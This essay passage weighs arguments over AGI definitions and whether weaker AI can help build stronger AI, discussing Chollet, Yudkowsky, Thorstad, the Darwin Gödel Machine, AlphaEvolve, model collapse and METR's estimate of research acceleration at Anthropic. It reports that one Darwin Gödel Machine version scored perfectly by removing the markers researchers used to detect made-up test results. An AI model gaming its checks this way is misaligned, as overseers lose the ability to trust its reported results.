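That is a fair criticism of anyone who keeps predicting that machines will fail at the next task and never admits to having been wrong. But in February 2026 sceptics had a more specific case. A month later ARC Prize showed that the leading models could do almost nothing in games that many ordinary people completed on their first attempt. The sceptics were right that the February models lacked an important ability, which Chen and colleagues' list of successes hadn't revealed. By September the best model had that ability, so anyone who had expected the weakness to last was wrong.

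Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* criticises Chen and colleagues for judging intelligence only by what a system does. It treats intelligence as an inner state that lets someone doubt, weigh evidence and respond to a changing world. It recommends describing what machines do without calling it thought. Like Searle's objection, this argument sets no limit on what a machine can do.

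Another objection is that people and language models are not comparable, because nobody fully knows how human intelligence works, whereas engineers built the models and know that they trained them to predict text. But engineers understand the training procedure much better than the mechanisms it produced, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Even a complete explanation of how a machine works would not show that it was unintelligent, just as a complete explanation of the brain would not show that people are unintelligent.

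### A contested concept

More evidence may never settle the argument over the word "intelligence". The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested" concepts, such as art and democracy, which competent speakers keep disagreeing about because they use the words to praise things as well as describe them. Two critics may know everything about how a painter worked and still disagree about whether the result is art. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that "intelligence" has several of the same features, but leaves open whether the word meets all of Gallie's conditions.

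It therefore proposes that anyone assessing a claim of AGI should ask who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who can check it and who can change it. Huang's claim does badly because he gave no definition, his company stood to gain, and nobody outside the company had agreed to verify it. ARC Prize's result does better because an organisation other than the developer ran the test under published rules and stated in advance what a perfect score would and would not prove.

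Evidence can still change the answer under each definition, even if we can't use it to choose between them. In March, AI systems clearly didn't meet any definition based on efficient learning, but after September that was no longer obvious.

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has pointed out that vagueness about AGI matters more as AI gets closer to it. A pilot can leave Sydney for "London" without knowing which of the city's airports she will use, but she needs to know before she lands. In 2015 no machine was close to meeting any serious definition of AGI, so people could use the term loosely without disagreeing about any actual system. Now the best models meet some standards and fail others, and a law or contract that mentions AGI without naming a test would be very hard to apply. If Microsoft's AGI clause had still been in force in September 2026, a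 panel of experts might have had to decide whether Brockman was right.

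## Can AI systems short of human ability build generally capable ones?

In 2017 François Chollet, who later created the ARC puzzles, argued in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that no machine would ever rapidly build a series of better machines. His argument relies on the observation that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He inferred that a single brain can't do it, because with so many attempts somebody would have succeeded.

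Chollet expected "civilization as a whole" to create superhuman AI over centuries, with the help of books, computers, mathematics and the internet. But he thought the resulting AIs would be no more able than we are to build something greater on their own. They would contribute to civilisation, which would keep improving at its usual pace.

If Chollet is right, AI systems that fall short of people can help build AGI but can't build it by themselves. His evidence is weak, however. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum reply to his essay, objects that the same reasoning would count against anyone ever solving an unsolved problem. By 1900, billions of people had lived and died without flying a powered aeroplane, yet the Wright brothers flew one in 1903. Chollet could answer that they relied on what earlier engine builders and glider pilots had learned, but an AI system could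 rely on earlier work too.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in a reply published by MIRI. He thought Chollet's conclusion needed the general premise that once civilisation has put great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. Deep Blue had already refuted that in chess, and AlphaGo Zero took three days to go past everything people had learned about Go. If building AI is an exception, Chollet has to explain why.

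Yudkowsky also doubted that large groups of people think very efficiently. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves on an online forum, guided by four strong players. Kasparov won, although his opponents together had thousands of times as much brain matter. Speech and writing carry information slowly, and the parts of an AI system might be much better connected.

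Chollet argued that if intelligence alone gave people great power, those with exceptional IQs would solve the major outstanding problems and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that even Einstein had the same kind of brain as everyone else. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (½¹⁰), too few for natural selection to favour the genes much. Complex abilities are therefore nearly the same in everyone, and the differences between people are little guide to what other kinds of mind could do. Humans, for example, can build rockets, which even the smartest chimpanzee can't do.

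Chollet also argued that intelligence develops only in a suitable environment. Children who grow up without human company, for instance, don't acquire language. Yudkowsky agreed that every learner needs some experience, but disputed that it must need decades of it. He pointed out that humanity, too, worked out its knowledge without a teacher.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed most directly about what limits AI research. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagined researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but whose computers did not. He guessed that they might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their experiments. He thought that giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold. These numbers are guesses, but recent estimates of AI's effect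 on research also depend on what limits that research.

Chollet also claimed that science improves itself but advances only at a steady pace, because each advance runs into new obstacles. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science has advanced this way, but he blamed human institutions and noted that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its obstacles. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who agreed with other parts of Chollet's essay, thinks instead that science has accelerated because scientists use each advance to make others. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build better computers, which physicists use for simulations.

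Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet defeats the general premise, but his best examples are board games. A Go program gets the result of each game immediately, whereas an AI researcher may need weeks and a great deal of money to learn whether an idea works in a large model. Yudkowsky said he was testing Chollet's arguments, not trying to prove that an intelligence explosion would happen.

### When the maker is a civilisation

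Chollet's argument sharply distinguishes what one person can build from what a whole civilisation can build. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term *collective superintelligence* for an extreme case of a group's ability, a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms every current cognitive system across many very general fields. Humanity today can't qualify, because it is one of the current systems. But Bostrom thought it might count as approaching superintelligence compared with humanity in the Pleistocene, because the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since then.

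Our civilisation is not superintelligent by today's standard, but perhaps it is by a much older one, although human brains have hardly changed. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, including with tools. A modern engineer is probably no more intelligent than a mammoth hunter, but she has far more techne.

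The threshold claim depends on whether the threshold, T, measures individual intelligence or collective techne. If T is a level of individual intelligence, every human may be below it, but this would not prevent humans from building AGI, since no one has to build it alone. If T is a level of collective techne, a civilisation below it could reach it later by adding people, knowledge and instruments, without anyone becoming cleverer. To rule out AGI, a doubter would have to argue that our techne will stop growing before it reaches T.

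An AI system that is far from generally capable can still help a civilisation build one that is, as long as it does some part of the research faster, better or more cheaply than people do. Adding more minds doesn't always help. Kasparov's many opponents played him as a team and still lost, and Bostrom thought collective intelligence was best at problems that people can divide into parts. Much of AI research divides well, because researchers can write code and run experiments separately.

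### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good expected machines to take over the research completely. In the passage that *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* quotes, he had no doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" by building its own successors. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was willing to tell us how to control it, a condition that people often leave out.

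A machine that can design a better one won't necessarily start an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, and each later gain, as a percentage of the first machine's ability, is r times the one before. If r is ½, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never reaches 20 per cent. If r is 1, every generation adds another 10 per cent. If r is 2, the tenth gain alone is 5,120 per cent. Good's argument shows that there will be a next machine, but it doesn't show how large r is or how long each design will take.

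His machine was also better than every human at everything, so his argument doesn't apply to weaker systems. Those might still start a similar process by improving themselves to human level. Researchers had proposed studying self-improvement at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI became a field, but their attempts at it failed for half a century.

### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Those failures led many researchers to dismiss the idea of a program that improves itself without limit. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that they called it the "bootstrap fallacy". The usual examples were AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM searched for interesting mathematical ideas by making small changes to ones it already had, and Eurisko could also change the rules that guided its search. Both worked well at first and then stopped making progress.

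Hall gives a reason why such programs might always stop. A learner needs an inductive bias, and a stronger bias lets it learn faster but narrows what it can learn. A program with a strong bias therefore gets stuck once it has found everything its bias suits, while one with a weak bias is too slow to solve large problems. On this argument, no usable learning system could be fully general.

But Hall points out that, by this argument, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Like AM, it searches by making small changes, and each new structure increases the number of possible changes.

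Hall considers the scientific community the best counterexample. A scientist may never overcome the wrong bias for a problem, but other scientists have different biases, and eventually one fits. Hall sees no upper limit to what such a community can learn. He argues that if engineers could build one machine with human-level intelligence, they could build a community of them with the same unlimited ability to learn. He suggests that an average human mind might be just below the level needed for unlimited self-improvement, and that a research scientist might need an IQ of about 140. This is speculation, and he acknowledges that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate.

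Hall expected progress to be slow because the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming has turned out to be one of the things language models do best. Writing programs is a large part of AI research, so models could contribute to that research long before they could replace a good secretary.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts that it would then rapidly go far beyond it. He first considers how much growth an intelligence explosion would require. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad argues that claims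 of such rapid growth need extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry spent far more on research as each unit of research effort became 18 times less productive. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

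Bottlenecks could slow progress too. If AI makes nine tenths of a process infinitely fast and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold makes the whole job about 5.3 times faster. Chip factories take years to build, and transistors can't shrink much further because they are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

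Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown as fast, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in performance.

Chalmers had defended the opposite view, that a more intelligent designer is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He noted that a fairly small difference between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when there were more good ideas left to find. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

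These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence will keep growing explosively through many generations of machines, but much weaker reasons to doubt that today's AI can help to build AGI. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". AGI may be no further away than that, since the best systems already meet some definitions of it.

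### Programs that improve programs

In May 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, described a program that edits its own code. They called it the Darwin Gödel Machine, after an older proposal for a machine that would rewrite itself only when it could prove that the change was an improvement. Proving this is nearly always impractical, so their version tests each change instead:

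1. The system picks a coding agent from an archive that at first contains only one.
2. A language model reads a record of the agent's failures and suggests an improvement.
3. The agent edits its own code to make the change.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent. On another benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Progress was slower when the researchers prevented the system from improving the part that made the changes, or when it kept only the latest version of the agent. Keeping earlier versions helped because some mediocre agents eventually led to excellent ones.

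The system improved only the harness. For example, it gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The language model's weights never changed, so the system's progress could have stalled, as Eurisko's did. The system also sometimes cheated. When the researchers asked it to stop agents from making up results for tests they had not run, one version got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results.

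Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from May 2025, searches for algorithms. People supply a starting program and another program that scores the results. Gemini models then suggest changes, and the system develops the most promising versions further. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method until then, which dates from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

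AlphaEvolve also helped to train the models it was built from. It sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. The calculation therefore took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. This is a small example of Thorstad's bottlenecks, although engineers can give the system another part of the process to work on.

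### Model collapse

AI systems can also help build their successors by writing text for them to learn from. If nobody filters this text, it can get worse with each generation. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who named this *model collapse*, demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacement text, trained the next model on that, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

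The main cause is that rare things disappear. Suppose a fact appears in 1 per cent of texts and a model writes 100 new ones. Even if each new text has the correct 1 per cent chance of mentioning the fact, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them will. In that case the next model can't learn it, and neither can any that follow. Each model also makes mistakes, which become part of the next model's training data.

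The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed, also in 2024, that developers can avoid collapse by adding the new text to the old instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical model, the error after n generations of replacement is n times the original error. If the data accumulate, it is at most

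1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original. After ten generations, replacement makes the error ten times as large, while accumulation makes it at most 1.55 times as large. However many generations follow, the sum never exceeds about 1.65.

Accumulation stops the decline, but a model needs an outside check to learn more than its predecessor knew. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so about 82 per cent of the answers the next model learns from are correct. Despite its mistakes, the checker adds information that the model lacked. A checker that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would add none.

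For this reason, model collapse doesn't prevent models from learning from their own proofs and programs. Lean rejects invalid proofs, and a failed test reveals a mistake in a program. Model collapse is a greater danger in work that nobody can check well, including much of the judgment that research requires.

### AI systems as researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic tested AI agents on research with a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked the agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already identified these failures and worked out how to measure them, which is often the hardest part of the research. The result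 also doesn't show that the methods would work on much larger models.

The ability to choose what to investigate, which researchers call taste, is harder to test. One way would be to show a model pairs of research proposals and count how often it picks the one experts prefer. Experts disagree with one another, so even a good judge would not always match them.

A small test of this kind could easily mislead. Suppose a model agreed with the experts on 55 of 92 pairs, or 60 per cent. Somebody tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, so the model might have only a slight ability to judge proposals, or none.

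If experiments need little compute, a system can partly make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas and keeping the few that work, but this is much harder if each idea requires a large training run.

### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

Experiments on separate tasks can't show how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory. People's own impressions can mislead too. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that later models probably did speed programmers up, but by then the trials had become unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since AI often writes more code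 than a task needs.

In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work.

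The evaluators measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of successive Anthropic models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

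Progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of system. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

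Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

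### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment.

Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, doubling total progress without adding computing power any faster would require better methods to contribute three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

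Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour, L, and experimental computing power, C, matter equally, so that the rate at which researchers find better methods is proportional to

√(L × C).

If C grows no faster than before, finding methods twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, as Thorstad would expect, so the amount of labour has to keep rising. Cotra concludes that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. These estimates are close, but the formula is a simple assumption, and the programmers in METR's trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

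Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Counting only 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a large effect by November was less than 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

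Their forecasts depend on how they extend the trend. One model gives a median date of February 2027, while extending the growth in researchers' self-reported speed-up gives mid-2028. All the forecasts assume no serious obstacle appears. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but also that much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. In the median case of the model behind the February date, AI's research taste matches a median researcher's in September 2026. If AI's taste is worse than that, it could become the bottleneck.

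### What people still supply

AI systems have contributed to AI research in several ways, but people supplied essential parts of every project:

| Project | What AI did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Suggested and made changes to its own code | The language model, the programming tasks and the rule for keeping agents |
| AlphaEvolve | Wrote and revised algorithms | The problems, the starting programs and the scoring programs |
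| Research at Anthropic in 2026 | Probably caused most of the current acceleration | The company's goals, its major decisions and its computing power |

Some of the items in the last column didn't require intelligence that AI lacks. Human researchers also need chips, electricity and data, so needing them doesn't show that a system can't do research. The goals and tests matter more. In the first two projects, people decided what would count as success, and the Darwin Gödel Machine showed what can happen when a system can tamper with that decision.

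The evidence so far fits Chollet's picture of AI as one more contributor to civilisation, but not the steady pace he predicted. Systems that are still worse than people at some ordinary tasks seem to have nearly doubled the speed at which one company improves its models. Removing the human researchers would directly test whether these systems could continue the work alone. Lifland and colleagues use almost this standard for their 2027 forecast, which requires that a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
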